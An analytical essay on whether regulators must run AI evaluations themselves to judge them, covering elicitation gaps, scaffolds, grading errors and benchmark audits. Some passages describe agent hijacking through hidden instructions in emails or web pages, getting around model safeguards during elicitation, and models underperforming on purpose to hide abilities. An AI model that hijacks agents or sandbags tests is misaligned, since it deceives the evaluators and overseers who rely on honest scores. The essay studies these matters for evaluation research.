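# Tacit knowledge and learning by doing in judging AI model evaluations

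## AI evaluations and the argument that judging them takes practice

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. It consists of tasks, a set-up for running the model and a way of scoring the output. The companies that build large general-purpose models run evaluations before and after release and publish some of the results in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model. Specialist firms, academics and government institutes run evaluations too. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024), a study of the field by a British research body, describes how governments came to rely on the results: the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks, and the British and American governments obtained voluntary commitments from large companies to let public institutes test their models.

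Officials have to decide whether to believe a given result. A low score on a test of some dangerous ability may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the testers did a poor job of drawing it out. Some people argue that only those who run evaluations learn to tell the difference, so a regulator (here, any public body that has to act on evaluation results) that only reads other people's reports never acquires real judgment. The argument draws on sociological studies of laser building, laboratory replication and nuclear weapons design. These studies emphasize tacit knowledge, which people use but have not written down, and perhaps cannot write down in full. Whether the argument applies to AI evaluations depends first on what evaluators do day to day and how much of it they write down.

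### One evaluation from start to finish

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* gives a detailed official account of how a public institute tests whether a new model could help someone break into computer networks. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests the most advanced models, wrote it before February 2025, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute.

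The team begins with a risk model, which describes how an ability could lead to real harm, and looks for tasks that can stand in for the dangerous steps. For hacking, the institute makes heavy use of capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to find a secret string on a target computer. The team must decide which skills to cover, how hard the exercises should be, and whether to prefer narrow puzzles or long open-ended missions. Coverage matters because the institute found that performance could vary greatly between areas of cyber work, so a weak result in one area is little evidence of how the model would do in others. A published report normally gives the number and type of tasks, perhaps with a sample. It does not normally include the whole set, since a developer could train a model on it, and it rarely lists the candidate tasks that the team tried and rejected.

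The evaluation team next sets up the test. The AI Security Institute asks companies for a "helpful only" version of the model as well as the one they plan to release, because safety training can make a model refuse tasks it could do. The team then builds a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act, and chooses settings such as the temperature, which governs how varied the model's outputs are. Reports usually name the model and outline the scaffold but often omit the exact prompts. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, many papers on new models give too little detail about prompts for outsiders to recreate the test, and outsiders sometimes get lower scores than the developer reported.

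Before the scored runs, the team tries to get the model to show its full ability, a step called elicitation. The AI Security Institute rewords prompts, adjusts settings, trains the model further on similar material, finds ways around its safeguards and improves the scaffold. It tunes on different tasks from those in the final test, because tuning on the test questions would inflate the score. The model then attempts each task, often several times, and the team counts the successes.

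An evaluation report gives the score and sometimes the number of attempts, but it seldom includes how many prompts the team tried, how long it kept trying or why it stopped. The institute drafts its methods, its scoring rules and the form of its headline claims before it has access to a model, but that plan includes only general guidelines for elicitation. The team works out the final prompts, tools and settings once it has the model. The institute allowed one to two weeks for a standard round of tests, and several weeks only for worrying cases. It conceded that it was a long way from being able to claim that it could draw out as much as a well-motivated attacker might. Evaluators use the term "elicitation gap" for the difference between what a test drew out of a model and what a more skilled or better-resourced effort would draw out.

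A program can easily grade a capture-the-flag task by checking the submitted string. Open-ended questions require judgment, either from a human expert or from another model that works from a rubric listing what a right answer must contain. The AI Security Institute checks its model graders against expert scores and revises their instructions over several rounds. A report will name the kind of grader and may state how often it agreed with the experts, but it usually leaves out the rubric and the answers on which they disagreed. The score also needs a comparison, such as how well people do on the same tasks, and that depends on small decisions about whether participants may use the internet, how long they have, and whether they have any incentive to do well.

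Then someone should read the transcripts, the records of what the model wrote and did during each run. A model may fail because it lacks the skill, but also because a tool crashed or because it refused or misread an instruction. It may succeed through a shortcut that the task's author never intended. The institute's quickest tier of testing is automated, and close reading of individual successes and failures appears only in the next tier up. Outsiders see at most a few excerpts, chosen by the people whose work is in question. Ryan Burnell and colleagues complained in a 2023 *Science* article, which the Ada Lovelace Institute cites, that researchers rarely release even the results for each question, which are far less detailed than transcripts.

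Last, the team writes the report and turns the results into a claim, such as that the model falls below some level of concern. Many of the 16 experts whom the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed, from developers, evaluation firms, universities and civil society, found it hard to say what a score means for risk outside the test. Some omissions are deliberate. UK AISI keeps details of its methods confidential so that companies cannot game the tests. One interviewee said companies were reluctant to document their procedural decisions for fear of liability, and another worried that a company might have editorial control over what an outside evaluator publishes.

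These gaps have different causes. Secrecy, legal concerns and lack of space explain most of the missing prompts, rubrics and transcripts, and a law could require developers to give all of them to a regulator. But no disclosure rule would reveal why a tester felt that the model could do better than its results showed if the tester never put that feeling into words.

### The five premises

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

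1. The faults that matter in an evaluation often do not show in the report.
2. Noticing them is partly a tacit skill.
3. People gain that skill only by practice, which means by running evaluations.
4. Reviewing reports is not practice of that kind.
5. No manual, contractor or software replaces the skill.

Therefore a regulator that has to judge evaluations must run evaluations itself.

The largest step in the argument is from missing information to tacit skill. If a fault becomes clear as soon as the regulator obtains the transcripts, a careful reader with the right legal powers can find it, and the remedy is better disclosure. The claim about tacit skill holds only if a reviewer who has run such tests can see a problem that another reviewer with the same complete file would miss.

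Even if people learn to judge evaluations only by running them, it does not follow that the regulator must run its own tests. It needs staff who have run evaluations, and it could hire them from the companies. The case for testing by the regulator itself requires a further premise, either that hired staff's skills become outdated as models and methods change, or that a public body cannot recruit enough skilled people. Both premises are plausible, but they are claims about labour markets and the pace of the field, which the sociology of tacit knowledge does not settle. The argument also does not establish which models the regulator should test. Its staff could maintain their skills on freely available models while someone else tested the one awaiting a decision.

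The argument has a strong form and a weak form. In the strong form, people learn to judge evaluations only by running them. One good counterexample would refute this, such as a group of reviewers who had never run a test but spotted weak elicitation as reliably as practitioners do. In the weak form, people learn to judge evaluations better and faster by running them than by other means. A few gifted reviewers would not refute that claim, but less follows from it. It gives a government a reason to value in-house testing, but spending the same money on hiring, long conversations with evaluators or wider powers to demand records might improve its judgment more. To show from the weak form that a government must test in-house, one would need evidence that the advantage of practice is large and the alternatives are poor.

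### Who has argued for which part

No single publication appears to state all five premises and draw the conclusion. The parts of the argument come from different people, who often used them to support something else.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says independent evaluations check companies' claims, give developers useful feedback, advance the science of testing and keep the government aware of emerging risks. State bodies can also draw on national security information that others lack. AISI does not list developing officials' own judgment among its reasons for testing. It comes closest on its website, where it says it was founded because the heart of government needed technical expertise. Much of that expertise came from hiring people who already had it. An independent report that the UK government published on the taskforce that grew into the institute lists recruits with experience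 at DeepMind, Microsoft, Redwood Research and two academic or non-profit safety centres, all hired so that the state could work directly on frontier models. The British case therefore fits the claim that a government needs people with practical experience, and the UK government got its first such people by hiring them.

The idea that measuring AI also teaches the people who do it predates the institutes. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) proposed that governments build their own capacity to track AI systems. They counted a body of public servants able to analyse advanced technology among the benefits of doing this in-house, and wrote that testing deployed systems would create "knowledgeable staff within government" who could design better rules. Jack Clark was by then at Anthropic, a developer that such rules would cover. Their example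 of good practice was the American standards agency NIST, which in 2019 tested more than a hundred face recognition systems and documented how accuracy differed between demographic groups. But they make the point about skill in passing and stop well short of the strong form of the argument. They would let governments subcontract parts of the work as long as officials set the objectives and kept the core infrastructure. They also expected that reading papers and estimating the computing power behind each result could give officials intuitions about which researchers can run very large experiments.

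*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes, including aviation, medical software and accounting, and advises AI safety institutes to build expertise and capacity "by doing audits of advanced AI". This is one of several recommendations. The study compares who does what in each industry but doesn't measure whether regulators who test judge better than those who do not, so its advice is informed opinion in favour of the weak form of the argument.

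In the memo *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager, O'Brien and colleagues observe that building some evaluations takes rare technical and subject expertise. A test of whether a model could help a beginner make a pathogen may call for prompting skill, questions from biologists, classified data and attempts to defeat the model's safeguards. They add that interpreting results accurately can require extensive knowledge of how the evaluation was developed, including its technical approach, its makers' expertise and their access to the model. This supports the claim that reports often leave out what matters. It is weaker evidence that judging evaluations takes tacit skill, since someone can write down most of what they list, and they suggest that evaluators may want detailed reporting on development. Their four ways of getting evaluations built include using contractors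 and funding outsiders through grants, but they warn that a public body that knows too little about an outsider's work will struggle to control its quality.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's interviews are the nearest thing to testimony from practitioners. Seven of the 16 interviewees said a lack of expertise made it hard to recruit evaluators or interpret results. Some feared that regulators lacked AI expertise and could not match company salaries. The Institute concludes that as long as there is no certification or mature market for evaluations, regulators have limited reason to trust a developer or its contractor without doing their own checks. This is the closest the study comes to the argument's conclusion, but the reason is a lack of trust and standards, and a certification scheme could provide both without any official running a test.

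In the podcast *Elliot Jones on the Importance and Current Limitations of AI Testing* (Frazier, Jones and Patja, 2024), Elliot Jones, who co-wrote the Ada Lovelace study, said he expected the government institutes to train junior people who want to learn evaluation without joining a company. He expected some of them to leave later and found auditing firms. Practice inside government would then produce skilled people, but some of them would become the contractors that, according to the argument, regulators should not depend on.

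### The case for reading, questioning and hiring

Other writers would have regulators judge evidence that someone else produces. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), governments should require developers to report their models' capabilities, any incidents and the hardware they hold, and should protect whistleblowers. The proposal accepts that benchmarks, the standard question sets developers use to compare models, often miss important capabilities. A regulator that only read reports would have to learn what the benchmarks missed from the same developers or from whistleblowers.

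A reader can also learn much of what a report leaves out by asking for it. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends that officials ask what an evaluation targets, who it is for, and what action a given result would trigger. One of its interviewees wanted evaluators to publish their plans beforehand, so that a bad result would be harder to hide. A regulator with legal powers could also ask for the prompts, the number of attempts and a random sample of transcripts. It would see the work of every developer it supervises, whereas a team that runs its own tests knows its own habits best. This range helps a regulator compare evaluations, and it would not get that range from running a few tests itself.

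Experience in other industries gives this view some support. Stein and colleagues found that where a public body oversees a private auditing market, its staff can be generalists who assess auditors and procedures. They report that in several regimes, including aviation and nuclear cybersecurity, public bodies learned through continued access to information until they could write standard guidelines and leave more of the auditing to private firms. For AI, they would still involve public bodies directly in the most safety-critical model tests, because they consider the risks uncertain and developers' claims costly to verify. They would leave governance audits and simpler benchmark tests to private evaluators under public oversight.

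Practice guarantees less than the argument supposes. An academic who builds evaluations told the Ada Lovelace Institute that "People doing evaluations don't even know what evaluations are". Experienced testers also depend on what others tell them. The AI Security Institute holds that outside evaluators need the company's internal results for calibration, and regular technical discussions with the staff who know the model best about elicitation techniques and other topics. If such discussions improve a tester's judgment, they may also improve a reader's, and the strong form of the argument has to explain why they would not.

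The rival view currently lacks trustworthy evaluators whose work people could read. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) surveys a growing literature arguing that evaluation evidence is credible only if outsiders can examine models independently of the developers. It also describes auditors as lacking shared standards, tools and legal protection. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes closing this gap with a profession of independent verifiers, who would have to show through observed performance that they can design tests and recognise when evidence does not support a conclusion. This standard partly supports the argument for practice, since it requires evaluators to show their skill at the work. There are not yet criteria or institutions for accrediting AI evaluators, so a regulator that wants to rely on good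 ones has to work out for itself who they are.

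## Weak elicitation and what shows it

If a model solves a test task without cheating or a lucky guess, it can do that task, but a failure shows only that it failed with the prompts, tools and limits the testers gave it. A score is a lower bound on ability, since testers who worked harder or knew the model better might have got a higher one. That makes weak elicitation a good test of the first premise, that important faults often do not show in a report.

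METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own, explained in 2024 guidelines why evaluators should care about the gap between a model's test results and what it could do with better elicitation. Thieves or a company's own staff could train the model further. Users of a widely released model will try many approaches, and it is hard to estimate how much clever prompting could improve its results. An outside evaluator may also suspect that the developer adjusted the model to fail the test's tasks while keeping most of the ability.

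The bound also goes out of date, as Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* discusses. A developer can test a model against a stand-in for the strongest attacker it expects. But if it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), the stand-in would have to represent the whole machine learning research community. That community's training methods and scaffolds may improve a great deal, so the developer has to forecast the improvements or keep retesting.

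An evaluation score measures the model together with its scaffold. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, planted nine flaws in a piece of software and set a very small model to find them. Inside a pipeline with hand-written pattern detection, a prepared collection of exploits and a tool that confirmed crashes, the model found all nine. Without the hand-made parts, it found none that a crash confirmed, though it pointed to the right line of code for two. The score of zero therefore underestimates what someone could do with the model, although the score of nine should not be credited to the model alone. The test used one target with planted flaws, so the size of the difference may not carry over to real software.

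### What lowers a score

METR's guidelines sort failures by how an evaluator should treat them. Spurious failures come from a bug or bad habit that a small fix would remove on any task, such as software that cuts off the instructions. Evaluators should correct these even during the final test, if necessary by counting the run as a success. "Real" failures, such as muddled reasoning about a difficult concept, have no obvious fix. Evaluators should work on them with practice tasks but let them stand in the final score. Tradeoffs are failures that are easy to fix on one task, but the fix does harm on others. METR called its recommendations informed guesses, and it had not yet used them in a full evaluation or confirmed that failures fall into these groups.

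Poor prompts are often easy to spot in transcripts. The model may receive only half an instruction, ask an absent user for permission, or describe what a human should do next instead of doing it. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a large set of tests of AI agents, reports that the benchmark's instructions sometimes conflicted with the scaffold's. A reader can find such a conflict if the report prints both sets of instructions, but can't tell from the printed prompt that a bug cut it off on its way to the model. Reports also often omit the exact prompt. Ko and colleagues audited 159 medical papers from leading journals and found it in only 49.1%.

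If a report lists the tools a model had, readers can easily spot a missing one, such as a web browser for tasks that need the web. A broken tool, or one that the model ignores, shows up only in the transcripts. In the study *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, the AI Security Institute told models to call a tool on every turn, but two of its agents did so on fewer than half their turns. The institute ran nine models on 71 hacking exercises, with ten attempts at each, which produced 6,390 transcripts. Many were longer than 10,000 words, so finding such a pattern requires counting as well as reading.

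Refusals are the clearest example of failures that are weak evidence about ability. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) separates hard refusals, in which the model openly declines the task, from soft ones, in which it stops engaging and gives no reason. Scoring programs usually count both as failures. A hard refusal is easy to recognise in a transcript, but a soft one can look like incompetence. In the AI Security Institute's study, several agents gave up on difficult tasks, and about 30% of their messages claimed in effect that the task could not be solved with the information provided. An evaluator has to decide whether the model concluded this after a fair attempt or used it as an excuse to stop. Either way, readers of the report see a low success rate, unless the evaluators counted refusals separately or also tested a "helpful only" version of the model.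 Models may also underperform on purpose, and the transcript may look normal when they do.

A limit on tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, can end a run before the model has finished. The transcript then breaks off or ends in a rushed guess. Models also submit unchecked answers with most of their budget left, often enough that METR lists this as a fault. Readers can't judge whether a limit mattered from its size alone, but they can from a graph of success against tokens used, because the curve flattens if more tokens would not have helped. Time limits can also cause failures unrelated to the model. If the servers are busy, an interactive task may expire while the model waits.

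An unsuitable scaffold is the hardest of these causes to see, even with every transcript. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 worked through a four-step plan inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold. It realised at the last step that its solution was poor, but submitted it anyway. The transcript doesn't show whether the fault lay with the model or with a scaffold that encourages it to tick items off a list. To find out, METR had to run the same model on the same tasks in a different scaffold.

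### Models that are out of date when the paper appears

If testers use an old model, or the cheaper version of a current one, the transcripts look normal. A reader can notice the problem as easily as the evaluator can if the report names the exact model and gives the date of the test.

Academic papers often do neither. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) used a language model to extract details from 18,574 papers published between 2022 and early 2026 that tested language models on applied tasks. They compared the best model in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of testing, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. In the median paper, the best model was 10.45 points behind, a larger gap than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the later, larger Claude Opus 4.5.

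The size of that gap depends heavily on when the tests are assumed to have taken place. Only 18.4% of the papers that Gringras and Salahshoor could read in full stated a test date. For the rest, they assumed that the test happened 180 days before publication. Assuming a full year instead reduces the median gap to 3.83 points, and assuming no delay raises it to 14.84. In the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was 3.52. Authors who report dates may also choose newer models, so this smaller figure may not apply to the other papers. The gap was above zero under every assumption they tried, and it grew by about four points per year of publication.

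The audit's figures on missing information do not depend on the assumed dates. Among papers that tested a model with a reasoning mode, in which it works through a problem at length before answering, 21.2% stated whether the mode was on. Among those that tested a model able to use tools, 5.6% stated whether it had access to them. Only 1.18% reported every setting that applied to their model, yet Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general. They did not rerun any of the tests, so they cannot say how many conclusions a newer or better-equipped model would have overturned. They also studied academic papers on subjects such as medicine, law and education, whereas a government deciding about a new model would rely more on system cards and specialist evaluations.

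### How much difference repeated attempts make

Suppose a model solves a task in 20% of attempts. The chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so the chance that it succeeds at least once in ten attempts is about 89%. One report could give 20% and another 89% for the same model on the same task.

One of the calculation's two assumptions is that somebody can recognise a success. A hacker looking for a password knows at once when one works, so 89% is the relevant figure. A beginner who asks ten times for a laboratory procedure might get two good answers and eight bad ones and be unable to tell them apart, so the 20% chance that any one answer is right is more relevant.

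The other assumption is that attempts are independent, with the same 20% chance each time. It often fails when the 20% is an average over many tasks. A model that solves two tasks out of ten every time and never solves the other eight scores 20%, and it would still have solved only those two after a hundred attempts at each. A reader needs the number of successes on each task to tell this model from one with a 20% chance on every task.

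The number of attempts also matters when a model never succeeds. A model with a true success rate of 5% will fail ten attempts in a row about 60% of the time, and one with a rate of 26% will still do so about 5% of the time. Ten failures therefore don't show that a model can't do a task, but a reader who knows the number of attempts can work out how high the success rate could plausibly be.

For example, in January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, the NIST testing centre now called CAISI, published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. It describes an experiment on agent hijacking, in which someone hides instructions in an email, file or web page so that an AI agent reading it does something harmful. Across five harmful tasks, the average success rate was 57% with a single attempt at each attack and 80% after 25 attempts.

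If every attack had the same independent 57% chance each time, nearly all of them would have succeeded within 25 attempts. The rate reached only 80%, so some attacks must have had almost no chance of working. CAISI's breakdown by task supports this, since some tasks succeeded far more often than others. Repetition raised the success rate, but much less than one would predict from the average alone. Repeating a test gives evaluators a better measurement, but calculating the effect of repetition from a published average may overstate the danger.

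### What other people got out of the same model

The same experiment contains the sharpest rise in a published score from better elicitation. CAISI used AgentDojo, a public hijacking test that researchers at ETH Zurich had built, to evaluate an agent running on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. Staff from the American and British institutes then developed new attacks against this model, using some tasks for practice and others for the final measurement. The strongest new attack worked 81% of the time. The test measures a model's weaknesses, but as in a test of abilities, the first score was a lower bound, and other people with more time and a fresh approach got a much higher one. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings that the team had not used to develop them.

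CAISI's account is less informative about how much skill this took. Its staff spent several days fixing bugs in the public test and extending it, and the attacks came from professionals, but the account does not compare them with novices. NIST later advised that security tests must keep adapting as attackers do, and it recommended competitions in which people try to break real systems. Such competitions draw on a much wider range of attackers than any one institute employs.

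Evidence about scaffolds is more mixed. Riegler and colleagues cite work by Liu and colleagues on a system called AgentFlow, in which one model passed between 20% and 80% of the tasks on an 89-task benchmark, depending on which publicly ranked scaffold it ran in. A ranking encourages teams to tune their scaffolds to its tasks, so some of that difference may not carry over to other work. Even so, someone who saw only the lowest result would have badly underestimated what the model could do.

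METR's own measurements show smaller gains. METR (2024) tested successive versions of GPT-4 with increasingly elaborate scaffolds on 195 fairly easy tasks. With a simple scaffold, the model solved 5% before OpenAI's further training, while the June 2023 version, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions and answer as an assistant, solved 30%. That gain was about as large as the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold. METR then added better tools and prompts, and had the model generate eight possible actions at each step so that a second model could choose the best. The score rose to 38%, but the difference could be due to chance. Two publicly available scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one with the same model, and METR concluded that testers can easily make a model perform worse by accident.

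The set-up may have exaggerated these gains, because METR had spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model and had chosen some tasks because a similar agent could already solve a few of them. The set-up may also have hidden larger gains, because METR could train the models further only through OpenAI's public service and left many known techniques untried. *Frontier Lag* cites METR as having shown that elicitation makes much more difference than a change of model version. These 2024 figures, at least, do not support so strong a claim, because the large gain came from the developer's own training and METR's later work on the scaffold added little.

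METR now runs most of its measurements in two general scaffolds. ReAct lets the model act, look at the result and act again. Triframe has copies of the model advise, propose several actions and rate them before one is carried out. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, an outside critique, argued that METR's scaffold was "almost certainly worse" than Claude Code and Codex, the coding products of Anthropic and OpenAI, and that METR's results therefore understated recent progress.

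METR's tests did not support this suspicion, though it was reasonable. In February 2026 METR compared the scaffolds by time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Claude Opus 4.5 did about equally well in Claude Code and in ReAct. When METR repeatedly resampled its data to check how stable the results were, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and GPT-5 did better in Codex than in Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. METR also gave Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code, and the preliminary result barely changed. Earlier trials with other models had also found no major improvement.

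METR admitted that its versions of the commercial scaffolds had rough edges, and that a model made for Codex might do better in Codex. Preliminary results suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. If that holds, an evaluator who used one scaffold for both would underrate one of the models, and readers of the report could not tell.

These results suggest that skilled effort matters most when the starting point is poor, such as when old attacks are used on a new model or when the model lacks basic training as an assistant. Once competent people have built a decent set-up, further work tends to add less. But even when the average gain is small, a new trick might greatly improve performance on one dangerous task.

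### What a careful reader could have inferred

A good report can let readers spot some weak elicitation without a feel for the work. US AISI (2024), in its report on OpenAI's o1 model before release, gave separate sections to the design of the agent, the number of attempts and their cost, statistical uncertainty, the sampling settings and the review of transcripts. With that information a reader can catch an old model or too few attempts, and can often catch a tight token limit. The reader needs to know that these things matter and do some simple arithmetic.

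METR's guidelines also list warning signs that readers can look for if a report gives results for each task. A model that fails many easy tasks has probably been held back by its set-up. On a task marked out of ten, scores of 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 on repeated attempts suggest crashes, ambiguous instructions or guessing. A practice score far above the final score suggests that the testers tuned the scaffold too closely to the practice tasks. Readers can ask whether the evaluators first tried their whole procedure on a well-understood model. METR also suggested trying the elicitation on a "password-locked" model, which is trained to hide an ability until it receives a password. This shows whether the elicitation can recover an ability the testers know the model has.

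If a tool crashed or the software cut off an instruction, evaluators can still write an accurate and thorough report of the test they meant to run, and the report may show no sign of the fault. Transcripts reveal these faults, and readers don't always need much training to find them. One of METR's tests for a spurious bad habit is that attentive people who can follow complex instructions should be able to detect and correct it without special knowledge of the subject. METR also expected that an outside reviewer could read the transcripts of the final runs to check how evaluators had handled failures. If METR is right, giving reviewers access to the transcripts would expose many hidden faults.

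Testers who run an evaluation themselves can still miss a fault in it. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports a serious flaw in a scaffold supplied with the benchmark TAU-bench. The scaffold's prompt included examples taken from the test itself, which could have inflated the scores. The researchers found this only after completing their runs, when they analysed the logs with automated tools.

The remaining faults can't be established from the file alone, however complete it is. A careful reader could have noticed that the attacks behind the 11% result on AgentDojo were older than the model and suspected that the figure was too low, but could not have arrived at 81% by reading. Reading also can't establish that a scaffold suits one model better than another. Even reasonable suspicions can be wrong. The critic of METR's scaffolds had a sensible doubt, but only a test could show whether it was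 right.

So the first premise holds for most reports as people now write them, and for a smaller group of faults even in good ones. Because of those faults, someone needs to run more tests, though not necessarily the regulator. METR's guidelines ask evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and ideally to have another team try. A reader can check whether another team tried and what it found. If none did, the reader has to judge how far to trust the first team's declaration, which depends on how well that team knows what others could have tried.

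## Flawed grading and misleading scores

A score can be misleading even when testers elicit everything a model can do. The grader, meaning whatever decides whether an answer counts as correct, may make mistakes. Some tasks may have no fair solution. The model may know the answers from its training, or find a way to score without doing the work. Weak elicitation only makes a model look worse than it is, but these faults can raise or lower a score.

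Auditors have found many such faults in well-known tests. Their accounts usually show whether the evidence was in the report, the task files (the questions, reference answers and scoring code) or the transcripts. Some faults were detectable only by running the test again.

### How grading errors change a score

A grader has two error rates. The false rejection rate is the share of correct answers that it marks wrong, and the false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that it marks right. If the true rate is the share of tasks that the model really solves, then:

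observed score = true rate × (1 − false rejection rate) + (1 − true rate) × false acceptance rate

Suppose a model solves 60% of the tasks, and the grader rejects 30% of correct answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones. Correct answers contribute 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 to the score and wrong ones contribute 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02, so the reported score is 44%. This is 16 points too low, and readers can't tell that from the score.

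With this grader, a perfect model would score 70%, and a ten-point gain in the true success rate would add only 6.5 points to the score. The grader also scores weak models too high. When a model's true success rate is below about 14%, the grader wrongly accepts more answers than it wrongly rejects, so a model that solves 10% of the tasks scores 11.5%.

Anyone who knows both error rates can calculate the true accuracy by subtracting the false acceptance rate from the score and dividing by one minus the sum of the two rates. Here that gives (0.44 − 0.05) / 0.65 = 0.6. Evaluators can estimate the rates by asking experts to regrade a random sample of answers, including some that the grader accepted.

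The formula is simplest when the error rates depend only on the grader, but in practice they also depend on the model. A model that has memorized the official solution can pass a needlessly strict test, so the grader will reject fewer of its correct answers. If the false rejection rate for that model were 10%, a true rate of 0.6 would give a score of 0.56, and the model would appear 12 points better than an equally able one that had never seen the solutions.

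### Tests that reject working code

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. Each pairs a user's report of a bug or missing feature with the tests that came with the project's own fix. The model sees the report but not the tests, and it gets credit only if its code passes all of them. OpenAI released the set in 2024 after three engineers had read each of 1,699 problems from an earlier version and removed the faulty ones.

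By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score on SWE-bench Verified moving from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company checked whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. At least six engineers independently reviewed each of the 138 problems that o3, an earlier OpenAI model, did not consistently solve over 64 runs, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems.

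In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required details of the official fix that a good solution did not need. One problem involves changing a diagram-drawing tool, and its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which is not mentioned in the problem description. A programmer who chose another name would fail before the tests checked anything. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that the problem did not include. One official fix dealt with three separate issues in a mathematics library, and the tests checked all three even though the problem described only one.

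The audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the full set. If nobody could pass them fairly, a flawless programmer would score about 84%, just three points above the best model. That ceiling is approximate because OpenAI called the faulty problems "extremely difficult or impossible". The audit covered only problems that a model had often failed, so it was well suited to finding tests that are too strict but not tests that are too lax. Yu and colleagues had earlier found that agents passed 5.2% of the set's tasks without a correct fix.

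OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark built in a similar way, but withdrew the advice after auditing that benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. The best pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' existing attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents that could also run the code then examined the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%.

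The engineers formed their own view from the problem, the tests and the official solution before they saw the filter's analysis. The two reviews disagreed most about tests so weak that incomplete work could pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. Roughly a quarter of the tasks had some other fault, usually a mismatch between the instructions and the tests. A model that scores 80.3% must have passed some of those too, perhaps by guessing well or knowing the official fix.

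OpenAI's models compete on both tests, so the company gains if readers blame the models' failures on the tests. But its worked examples come from public tasks, and any programmer can check them.

### Faulty questions and answer keys

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists review six physics benchmarks, matching each question to someone who knew its subfield. The physicists first checked whether the question made sense and the reference answer was right. If both were true, they decided whether the model or the grader had erred.

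A person with little knowledge of physics could spot some of the grading errors. One question asked for the tension in a rope around three balls, in terms of the weight P of each ball. The reference answer was √6P/18, and GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, answered P/(3√6). The two answers are equal, since multiplying the top and bottom of P/(3√6) by √6 gives √6P/18. The grading program compared how the two expressions were written and gave the model zero.

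In the three benchmarks that used existing exercises and exams or questions of similar difficulty, the physicists blamed the benchmark or the grader in 148 of 152 cases and the model in only four. In the two benchmarks that graded by fixed rules, most cases were grader errors. In the third, which also used a language model as a judge, 18 of the 22 cases came from faulty questions or reference answers.

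The corrected scores are much higher, but some of the rise follows automatically from how the corrections were made. On the physics questions in *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of difficult questions written by experts, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after an audit cut the number of questions from 202 to 116. Dropping 86 questions on which the model scored zero would by itself raise 47.3% to about 82%, so the higher score depends heavily on whether the reviewers were right to drop them. For this benchmark, the reviewers also checked only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol got wrong every time, so they could not find wrong answers that the grader had accepted.

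CritPt, a set of research-level physics challenges, is different because outsiders could not see its official answers. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had reported a score of 32.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol on 70 challenges, without saying which answers it had marked wrong. Ansari and colleagues' physicists solved 56 of the challenges themselves. The model scored 82.6% on these with the original wording, and 87.5% on the 54 that remained after repairs. The smaller set may have been easier than the full one, but the team concluded that most of the gap came from differences in evaluation rather than flawed questions. It could not identify which answers Artificial Analysis had misjudged.

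FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, had errors in far more than the 7% of problems first estimated by Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs it. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on the page for *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a thorough human review would follow. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that Epoch AI then corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, a total of 42%.

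According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the errors were "small but critical", and correcting them raised scores across the board but left the ranking of models similar. Anyone using the old version to choose between two models would probably have chosen well, but a regulator checking whether a model had passed a fixed level of ability would have been misled. Outsiders had little chance of finding the errors, since Epoch has published only 12 of the problems.

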